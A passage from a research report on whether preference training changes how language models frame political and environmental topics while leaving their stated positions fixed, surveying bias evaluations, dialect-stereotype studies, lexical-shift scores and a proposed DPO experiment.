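$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for these two graders. If it describes the same ratings as the 92 percent, the agreement expected by chance was about 82 percent, and the graders achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on it.

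The graders disagreed about presentation as well as substance. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of responses with "notable imbalances in persuasion and clarity", which Claude marked as uneven. A model that drifted towards writing more persuasively for one side could therefore pass or fail depending on which grader its developer chose.

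Human raters agreed with each other less often than models did, 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models are more consistent than people, but models may also agree because they share habits. If most assistants have learned to treat "water resources" as neutral wording, they will agree that it is neutral, while people with different views of rivers might not.

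The table sets out which of the two companies' criteria could catch each kind of framing.

| Criterion | Loaded terms | Lopsided emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: user invalidation | Yes, if they belittle the user's view | No |
| OpenAI: user escalation | Yes, if they amplify the user's slant | Yes, if it amplifies the user's slant |
| OpenAI: personal political expression | No | No |
| OpenAI: asymmetric coverage | Only indirectly | Yes |
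| OpenAI: political refusals | No | No |
| Anthropic: even-handedness | Yes, if they make one side's answer more persuasive | Yes, if one side gets better evidence or fuller treatment |
| Anthropic: opposing perspectives | No | Partly, by scoring caveats |
| Anthropic: refusals | No | No |

Anthropic notes that a test comparing only the length of answers would miss "subtle bias in word choice", and that nearly every model would fail a test requiring words like "although" to appear in the same place in both answers. Anthropic describes its three criteria as a compromise and adds that very different measures of bias might give quite different results.

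### What the companies' rules say about wording

Both companies set requirements for their models that these evaluations don't test. OpenAI's Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), covers both terminology and emphasis. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to avoid "subjective terms" on sensitive or controversial topics where an objective stance is appropriate, unless they are quoting or citing a source. It also forbids them to steer users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints".

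In one of OpenAI's examples, two answers differ almost only in framing. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved answer says "Absolutely!" and talks about history, family and freedom. The rejected answer also treats celebrating as acceptable, but dwells on the nation's failings and supporting social justice. OpenAI objects to its "heavy-handed emphasis on critical reflection and activism". A classifier that labelled only positions could easily give both answers the same label.

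Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has equivalent rules for Claude. On political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude by default to "adopt neutral terminology over politically loaded terminology where possible". Under a separate rule on honesty, Claude should never create false impressions, including through "deceptive framing" or "selective emphasis".

"Death tax" plainly breaks the rule on neutral terminology, but "livestock" and "water resources" probably don't, because they aren't partisan terms. Both companies define neutrality mainly in terms of disputes people already recognise. However, OpenAI asks its models to be respectful and give cultural context when they describe less mainstream traditions, which might help where a community regards a river as more than a water supply.

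The rules against steering and deception also concern what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's prohibition applies to a model pursuing "an agenda of its own", and Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs. A model can pick up a habit because it was slightly more common in the chosen answers of a preference dataset, without having an agenda or trying to deceive anyone. The honesty rule even encourages some framing. If a pet died of a preventable illness and its owner asks whether they could have acted differently, Claude should not say that nothing could have been done, but it may choose what to emphasize and "how to frame" it compassionately.

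Anthropic trains for some of this directly. Its "character training" uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A reward like this applies to vocabulary as well as opinions, since the term "death tax" reveals a political leaning as readily as an opinion does. It should discourage partisan wording, but it neither encourages nor discourages phrases that conservatives and liberals use equally often.

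Auditors can at least check models against published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts and used language models to judge how well 16 models complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent, with lower scores on some important rules, such as the one on avoiding political manipulation. An average over many rules can hide a poor result on one, so an auditor studying framing would need the separate score for the rule on terminology.

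### Overt and covert stereotypes

Research on race offers the closest precedent for a model improving on a test while a related behavior stays the same. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared what language models associate with African Americans when a prompt names the group and when it only includes text in African American English.

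For the second measure, they put a text into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. They then did the same with texts in Standardized American English. One version of the test used 2,019 tweets with translations, so each pair had the same meaning and differed only in dialect. They compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. Favourability in the table runs from −2 to 2.

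| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top adjectives, group named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Favourability, group named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Top adjectives, dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became much more favourable, while the covert ones, triggered by dialect, hardly changed. The abstract correctly says that human feedback can widen the gap between the two, but the gap widened because the overt stereotypes improved, without the covert ones getting significantly worse.

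The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the covert stereotypes stayed the same. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the data are compatible with an improvement of up to about 0.6 points or a worsening of up to about 0.3. Both are less than half of the 1.27-point improvement in the overt stereotypes, so the contrast between the two measures is secure. The cause of the contrast is less certain, because Hofmann and colleagues compared two released models, and the recipe for GPT-3.5 included SFT as well as preference training.

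A follow-up on newer models found another difference between naming an identity and signalling it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected more than 24,000 responses from Gemma 3 12B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In some prompts, the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man who works as a sales executive. Other prompts were in African American or Singaporean English and mentioned no identity. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black, and less often when the prompt was in dialect. Answers to dialect prompts were also more negative in tone on sensitive subjects, especially politics and religion.

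Haq and Saldías suspect that safety training teaches models to react to explicit keywords. But their dialect prompts were also chattier than the standard ones (the African American English version began with "Yo"), so the models may have been reacting partly to informality. The study tested finished models, so it cannot show what any one training stage contributed.

Covert association differs from framing. These experiments put the dialect in the prompt and measure a judgement about a person or a decision to answer. A prediction that a speaker is lazy is a claim about the speaker, whereas a change of framing presents the same position in different words. A model with strong covert associations could still write in neutral terms, and one with none could still frame every river as a resource. These results therefore do not show that preference training alters framing, but they do show that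 a model can improve greatly on direct questions while barely changing on a closely related measure, which a developer who ran only the direct test would have missed.

Mire and colleagues, whom Haq and Saldías cite, found that reward models often disfavour texts in African American Language. If so, preference training may push a model's prose away from that dialect, whatever opinion it expresses.

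### Audits that score framing itself

A few audits measure framing in models' own writing. Bang and colleagues did this in English in 2024, and Nadeem and colleagues later applied a similar approach to Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi.

Nadeem and colleagues assigned each headline its position and measured framing in three ways. GPT-3.5 sorted the headlines into 15 broad frames, such as economics, morality, and health and safety. Another program counted the people, countries and organisations that the headlines named, and a third scored how positive the headlines were about them. The researchers checked a fifth of the frame labels by hand and found reasonable agreement (kappa above 0.7). They warn that their tools for names and sentiment were trained mainly on English and may be less accurate in the other languages.

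These measures are too coarse to detect some of the changes that matter here. The two dam answers would probably both count as economic, since both are about power for the region. A program that counts proper names would detect the difference only if the second answer named the company, because "A company will block the river" identifies an agent without naming it.

The "more authoritarian framing in regional languages" that the abstract also reports is a change in stated positions, measured with the Political Compass. GPT models moved from the libertarian left in English to the authoritarian left in Pakistani languages. In headlines about religious minorities, models with more authoritarian questionnaire results tended to emphasize the state and its institutions, while more libertarian ones mentioned a wider range of groups. This suggests a link between framing and stated positions, though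 the comparison covers only a few models on one topic in Urdu. If the link is general, some changes of framing will come with a change of position that a questionnaire could detect.

*Frame In, Frame Out*, the study of 27 summarization systems, measured how often summaries frame their subject at all. This measure would detect a model that had started to frame more often, but not one that had replaced an old framing with a new one, because summaries with either framing would count as framed.

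*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, by Alessa and colleagues, uses "framing" to mean a change of sentiment between a text and its summary. A sentiment score might well distinguish "discourages" from "punishes", but "river" and "water resources" would probably score as equally neutral.

### When opinion tests do respond to framing

One could reasonably object that opinion tests are sensitive to framing. *Framing the Narrative* found that loaded wording in a question, even a few contested terms, can move a model's stated position a long way.

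However, this sensitivity to the questioner's framing does not reveal which term the model itself would choose. If a model's own words swayed it in the same way, a change of framing could show up on a questionnaire as a change of position, but this is conjecture.

This sensitivity also makes it harder to use opinion tests to check that a model's positions have stayed fixed. *Mind the Gap* addresses this by asking about each pair of values in five differently worded templates, and in one setting it adds the options "equal preference" and "depends". Without such options, an indifferent model has to choose one value, and a trivial change in its wording habits could determine which.

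Different kinds of test may not measure the same thing. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rate values in isolation, which values they choose when two conflict, and which appear in their spontaneous free-text answers. The study used 35 model configurations and 5,144 situations from four collections. Only 17 configurations gave usable data on behaviour, and in 10 of these the relation between ratings and choices held across the collections. The pattern of a model's ratings matched its choices more closely than it matched its free text.

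Chetvergov and colleagues did find some consistency. All 17 model configurations preferred their own earlier answers to alternatives the researchers supplied, but the order of the options also affected every configuration's choices.

The weak link between a model's ratings and the values in its free text supports the separation view's objection to tests of stated opinions, because it means stable ratings cannot guarantee stable prose. It does not show that the prose reveals the model's real values and the ratings don't. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that no single value profile holds up independently of the scorer, so part of the mismatch may come from the difficulty of identifying values in text. Values are also broader than framings, and a model can frame an issue differently while expressing the same values.

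### Which tests would notice

The table applies the tests to two changes in framing that leave the model's position the same. In the first, the model starts to say "death tax" instead of "inheritance tax". In the second, it starts to write about "the development of water resources" where it used to say that a company will block the river. Nobody has run the tests on these cases, so the answers are predictions based on how each test works.

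| Test | "Death tax" | "Development of water resources" |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with fixed options | No | No |
| Stance label on a free answer | No, or only as a false change of opinion | No, or only as a false change of opinion |
| Sentiment score | Possibly | Probably not |
| Broad frame categories | Probably not | Probably not |
| OpenAI's five axes | Probably, if the user's question has the same slant | Probably not |
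| Anthropic's paired prompts | Only if one side's answer becomes more persuasive | Not if both sides' answers use the phrase |
| Comparison of framing techniques across counterparts (Phan and colleagues) | Yes, if the model treats the two sides unevenly | Only if there is a suitable counterpart |
| Glossary of human-centred terms (Grasso and colleagues) | No | Yes, if the glossary includes the phrase |

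Questionnaires and stance labels miss both changes. The company evaluations can detect some partisan framing, and Phan and colleagues' method is better suited to detecting it. But nearly all of these tests measure a difference between two political sides. If a model uses a phrase equally for both sides, only a test that already lists that phrase would detect it.

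## How to measure a change of framing

A researcher can compare the whole vocabulary of two versions of a model to see which words have become more common, rather than searching for listed phrases. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) does this with an automated score. But the researcher can't tell from word counts alone whether the framing or the position changed, so they also have to label the position each answer takes. They also have to work out how small a change the test could detect.

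### The Triangulated Preference Shift score

The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) score compares how often a word appears in text from humans, a base model and the corresponding instruct model. Juzek and colleagues calculated it in four steps.

1. They took 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and cut each one in half, as Juzek and Ward had done.
2. The base and instruct versions of six models (Falcon 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Yi 1.5) continued the first half. The real second half served as the human text.
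3. From each text they took a window of 50 words, at the same relative position in the human, base and instruct versions, and recorded which words appeared in it. They treated forms such as "delve" and "delved" as one word.
4. For each word, they calculated the share of windows containing it in the human text ($H$), the base model's text ($B$) and the instruct model's text ($I$).

The fixed window keeps longer texts from having more chances to include a word. Recording only whether the word appears keeps a few repetitive texts from dominating the result. The score is then

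$$\text{TPS} = \min(I-H,\ I-B) - \max(0,\ B-H)$$

The first term is how much more the instruct model uses the word than the human text or the base model, whichever uses it more. The second term subtracts any overuse already present in the base model. The table applies the formula to four invented words.

| | $H$ | $B$ | $I$ | Score in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overuse mostly new in the instruct model | 2% | 3% | 9% | min(7, 6) − 1 = 5 |
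| Overuse mostly present in the base model | 2% | 8% | 9% | min(7, 1) − 6 = −5 |
| Instruct model drops a normal word | 8% | 8% | 3% | min(−5, −5) − 0 = −5 |
| Instruct model rises to the human level | 9% | 2% | 9% | min(0, 7) − 0 = 0 |

The score works as intended in the first two rows, but the other two show why it can't measure framing drift by itself. A score of −5 can mean that the instruct model uses a word either slightly more or much less than the base model. In the last row, the word became more than four times as common, but the score is zero because the instruct model's use only rose to the human rate. If a model began to write "water resources" as often as human engineers do, its framing would have changed without raising the score. Juzek and colleagues wanted to find overuse and report mainly upward shifts.

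The score, averaged over the six families, was 11.2 points for "these", 7.5 for "furthermore", 5.3 for "could" and 5.2 for "crucial". Most of the top words are stylistic, though "could" and "crucial" might affect framing if a model used them more for one side of an issue. The score also gives more weight to common words. If "death tax" went from 0.1 to 0.9 percent of windows, it would be nine times as common but would gain at most 0.8 points. Juzek and colleagues suggest that ratios might capture such changes better.

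A companion paper, *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), combines the word scores into one score for each model's text and divides the instruct model's score by the base model's. The ratio was above 1 in all six families, including 1.19 for Llama 3.1, 1.41 for Gemma 3, 1.42 for OLMo 2 and 1.73 for Falcon 3. A ratio above 1 is partly built into the method, because a word can have a positive score only if the instruct model uses it more than the base model does. The differences between families are more informative, but they don't show which stage of training caused them.

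Despite its name, the score cannot separate SFT from preference training, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge. They use "preference learning stage" for everything after pre-training. This is easy to fix for a model with public checkpoints by using the SFT checkpoint in place of the base model and the DPO checkpoint in place of the instruct model, though the score would still ignore positions.

### Holding positions fixed

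Labelling each answer's position lets researchers split a change in wording into two parts. The calculation below was devised for this report and is not a published measure of framing, but demographers use similar arithmetic to separate a change in death rates from a change in a population's age.

Suppose half of a model's answers about a dam support it and half are neutral. "Resource" wording appears in 20 percent of the supporting answers and 10 percent of the neutral ones, or 15 percent overall. The table shows four things that could happen during preference training.

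| | Share of answers that support the dam | "Resource" wording in supporting answers | "Resource" wording in neutral answers | "Resource" wording overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Only framing changes | 50% | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| Only positions change | 80% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Both change | 80% | 35% | 25% | 33% |
| Both change and cancel out | 80% | 17% | 7% | 15% |

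When only the framing changes, the whole 15-point rise is framing drift. The three-point rise when only positions change includes no framing drift, because answers that take the same position describe the dam as they did before. A simple word count would miss the change in the last row, where the overall rate stays the same because the model uses the wording less in both kinds of answer but supports the dam more often.

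To divide a mixed change, let $p_s$ be the share of answers with position $s$ and $q_s$ the share of those answers that use the wording. The overall rate is $T = \sum_s p_s q_s$, and its change is

$$T_1 - T_0 = \sum_s \bar p_s\,(q_{s,1} - q_{s,0}) + \sum_s \bar q_s\,(p_{s,1} - p_{s,0})$$

where 0 and 1 stand for before and after, and a bar denotes the average of the two. The first sum is the part due to framing and the second the part due to positions. When both change as in the fourth row, the overall rise of 18 points consists of 15 points from framing and 3 from positions. In the last row, the parts are −3 and 3.

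A researcher should calculate how often a wording appears among supporting answers separately for each question, then average the results. If training increased support for dams mainly on questions about irrigation, where "water resources" is the usual term, that term would become more common among supporting answers overall, even if the framing had not changed on any single question.

The result also depends on the position labels. A model that labels positions may treat "resource" wording as a sign of support, and so label some neutral answers as supporting because of their framing. Replacing that wording with a neutral placeholder before labelling would help. A harder problem is that "supporting" covers both lukewarm and enthusiastic answers, so a change in strength of support could still look like a change of framing.

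### Who or what should score the framing?

A researcher can count uses of a known phrase, but a framing can also consist of many small choices that no single phrase captures. Recognising that kind of framing requires a human reader or a model.

Human coders are still the usual standard for identifying frames. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, compared them with several kinds of language model on 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. They wrote a new codebook based on Entman's four framing functions, with definitions and rules for recognising each frame. Human coders consistently did better than generative models such as GPT and Claude, and smaller and older language models sometimes did too. The researchers always needed some human checking to decide which model to use.

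Human coding is slow and expensive, and Kunjar and colleagues warn that it can produce "coder frames", which coders find because they expected to. For framing drift, the obvious precaution is not to tell coders which version of the model wrote an answer. Recruiting coders who disagree about the subject would also help, since an irrigation engineer and a river campaigner will notice different things about "water resources".

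*Paired Completion* offers a cheaper method that doesn't ask a model for its judgement. Angus and O'Neill (2024), in *Paired Completion*, place a sentence with one framing before the text they want to score and measure how probable a language model finds the text as a continuation. They then repeat this with a sentence that has the opposite framing. The score for a text $x$ is

$$\Delta = \ln P(x \mid a) - \ln P(x \mid b)$$

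where $a$ and $b$ are the two opening sentences. If the log-probability is −40 after a sentence about a company blocking a river and −43 after one about developing water resources, the score is 3. The text is then about 20 times as likely to follow the first sentence as the second.

Paired Completion needs only five to ten example sentences for each framing. Angus and O'Neill ran 192 experiments comparing it with four other methods on machine-written texts about dog ownership, climate change, domestic violence and misogyny. It generally did at least as well as asking a model which side a text belonged to, though asking GPT-4 directly gave the best overall result. The best versions of Paired Completion were also less prone than the best direct prompts to favour one side in their errors.

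However, their opposed framings are mostly opposed positions. One example contrasts "Getting a dog will improve your life" with "Getting a dog will ruin your life". To measure framing drift, both sets of opening sentences would have to take the same position, and nobody appears to have tested the method that way. The sets would also need to match in length and formality. Angus and O'Neill used synthetic texts partly because models had picked up on such differences in human writing. Without that matching, a formal answer might fit the "water resources" sentences just because both are formal.

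A model that grades framing directly may share the framing it should detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a grader's biases mostly cancel out when it compares two versions of a model, because they affect both equally. But Kaplan adds that they don't cancel out if the grader can't detect any of the change. For example, if a grader scores answers for neutral language from 1 to 7 and treats both "river" and "water resources" as perfectly neutral, it gives every answer a 7. The measured difference is then zero, however far the model has shifted from one term to the other.

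There is a serious risk that the grader will find the new framing neutral, because it has usually been through preference training too, perhaps on similar data. Asking narrow questions can reduce this risk. For example, "Does the answer identify who will block the river?" has the same correct answer whether or not the grader finds the wording neutral. Paired Completion can also use a base model, which has had no preference training, and Angus and O'Neill expected it to work best with base models. Researchers should first test any grader on pairs of texts with a known difference in framing. If it can't tell these apart, its failure to find a change isn't evidence that there was none.

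### Auditing the preference data

Developers can also look for a slant in the preference data before training on it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted both answers in each pair into embeddings and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference using a few of 32 possible features. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers dropped descriptions that failed a check on new pairs.

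Finally, they estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is how much more strongly answer A shows the feature than answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The coefficient $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) measures the preference for the feature after controlling for length.

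Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both answers in every pair called a river a resource, we could not tell from the data whether raters liked the word. What a dataset can measure therefore depends on how developers generate the answers. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote several answers meant to reflect diverse values, and these differed more in content.

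Two of the preferences in Community Alignment concern framing. Answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism had a win rate 12 points higher than answers that did the reverse. Answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so Movva and colleagues think the second result arose because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. They warn that a reward model could still penalize this emphasis on prompts where the environment is relevant. A question about a dam would be one such prompt.

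Preference training could make the optimistic framing much more common. If the 12-point gap means that the more optimistic answer wins 56 percent of the time, then by the earlier amplification formula, training with a penalty strength of 0.1 would, at its optimum, raise that framing from 10 to about 55 percent of answers. Raters may have been responding to something else that goes with optimism, but a model can still learn the association.

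An audit of this kind could also help developers correct the preference data. In data from LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, Movva and colleagues found that raters often preferred harmful answers to refusals. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on 1,000 of the clearest examples and trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, with no loss in its other abilities. A developer could correct a framing preference the same way, but should swap only enough labels to remove it, because swapping them all would create the opposite preference.

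The audit will miss some framings. On average, its features captured about two-thirds of the predictive signal that a full reward model extracted from the same data. With only 32 features per dataset, a preference for "water resources" over "river" would probably not have its own feature. A direct count is better for testing a suspected phrase. A developer can select the pairs where both answers take the same position but only one uses the phrase, then check how often the answer with the phrase was chosen.

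The trained model needs to be tested, because people can miss side effects when they read the training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT datasets that looked ordinary but changed a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Machine learning researchers who read samples from 64 datasets identified the side effect in 63 percent of trials, when guessing would have given 50 percent. A leading language model identified it in 86 percent. Ordinary preference data may be easier to judge, because many of these datasets were designed to have surprising effects.

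Sparse autoencoders can also track changes inside a model. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when a model's existing features become active and does not create new ones. If a model has a feature for treating nature as a supply, researchers could check whether preference training makes it active more often.

### How small a change could the test detect?

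Showing that a model's stated positions stayed the same is harder than showing that its framing changed, because an imprecise test can miss a change in position. Kaplan's design for measuring changes in a model's behaviour deals with this problem in three ways, all of which would work for framing.

The first check is a null test, in which each model answers every question twice and the researcher compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. In one of Kaplan's sets of questions, the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the number expected by chance. If the same check on "resource" wording gave differences of three points, a three-point rise after preference training would be weak evidence of a change in framing.

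Kaplan also trains models on data with a known share of slanted examples, from none to all, while keeping the size of the training set fixed. Comparing these models with one trained on the same amount of unslanted data removes the effect of training itself. Varying the share shows how strong a slant must be before the test detects it.

The third part is a bound on how large the real change could be when a study finds "no change." Kaplan takes the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and reports the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains it. If support for the dam rises by 1 point with a standard error of 2, the interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3, so the bound is 4.3 points either way. A researcher could then say that positions had stayed the same if they had decided in advance to tolerate changes of up to 5 points, but not if they had chosen 3. A stricter study should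 fix its reference values for "no effect" before taking measurements, which Kaplan did not do.

This bound also limits how much of a change in wording could come from a change in positions. In the dam example, supporting answers use "resource" wording 10 points more often than neutral ones, so an undetected 4.3-point rise in support would add only about 0.4 points to the overall rate, far less than the observed 15-point rise.

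Precision depends mainly on the number of questions. Kaplan calculates that the smallest change a test will detect 80 percent of the time is 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 points in this example. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many questions. Adding reworded versions of a question improves precision less than adding new questions, because a model tends to answer all the versions alike. Kaplan therefore treats each group of versions as one unit when estimating the error.

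### An experiment that would answer the question

The most direct experiment would be to train a model on preference pairs in which both answers take the same position but frame it in opposite ways. Training should start from the SFT checkpoint of an open model such as Olmo 3, so that any change comes from preference training alone.

The researchers would first ask this checkpoint several hundred questions about rivers, forests, fishing and farming. A second model would rewrite each answer twice, once treating nature as a supply to manage and once naming the places affected and whoever is acting on them. Because the pairs are based on the checkpoint's own answers, they contain roughly the same mix of positions, so training does not pull it towards positions it rarely takes.

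Existing work offers two starting points for the rewriting. The rewriting prompt in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* includes the instruction to "change the framing entirely". Its sample rewrite of an opinion in favour of school uniforms adds two new reasons, so the experiment would need stricter instructions. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) had one model restate 191,817 factual claims in five framings and a second model check that the main assertion was unchanged. The second model rejected about 8 percent of the rewrites. But one of their sample rewrites cites "a widely recognized authority", which the original claim did not mention, so people should also check at least some of the pairs.

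The researchers would then use DPO to train three versions of the model on the same pairs. The "resource" answer is always labeled as chosen in the first version and as rejected in the second. The third version is the control, with the labels swapped on exactly half of the pairs for each topic and position. It gets the same amount of training on the same texts, but its labels don't consistently favor either framing. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) has already used random label swaps in DPO to test how well a method handles noisy data. Swapping 10 or 25 percent of the labels would provide the intermediate doses in Kaplan's design.

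Each version should be trained several times. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a similar experiment that trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on the same pairs under different labels, used five random seeds for each set of labels, and compared runs with matching seeds. The paper's confidence intervals cover only the variation between seeds, so the framing experiment would also need to account for variation between questions.

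The researchers would sample many answers to new questions before and after training. They would group the answers by the position they take and measure the framing within each group, using phrase counts, a check for whether the answer says who acted, and human coders who don't know whether an answer came from before or after training. They would also give the models an ordinary opinion questionnaire. Some of the new questions should cover topics missing from the training pairs, such as mining or office staff, to see how far the framing spreads.

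Training on these pairs would show whether preference training *can* change framing without changing stated beliefs, but not whether it usually does. To test that, the researchers would train two more versions on ordinary pairs from UltraFeedback, one with the original labels and one with half of them swapped. The three views imply different results.

| | Framing after training on the constructed pairs | Positions after training on the constructed pairs | After training on ordinary pairs |
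|---|---|---|---|
| Separation view | Follows the labels, including on related topics | Stay within the margin | Framing can change within positions |
| Style view | Follows the labels, perhaps only in the trained phrases | Stay within the margin | Length and formality change about equally across topics, and framing does not |
| Inseparability view | Follows the labels | Move too, and further at higher doses | Positions move if the wording changes enough |

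The constructed pairs mainly test the separation view against the inseparability view. They test the style view only weakly, because on that view a model learns whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and these pairs are designed to differ in framing. A defender of the style view could therefore accept the result but argue that real preference data is different, a claim the ordinary pairs would test.

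If positions did move, the researchers could help explain why by asking for the recommendation first on some questions and last on others. A larger shift when the recommendation comes last would suggest that the model's own description of the river had influenced it. If the shift were the same in both cases, it would more likely be a side effect of changing weights that framing and positions share.
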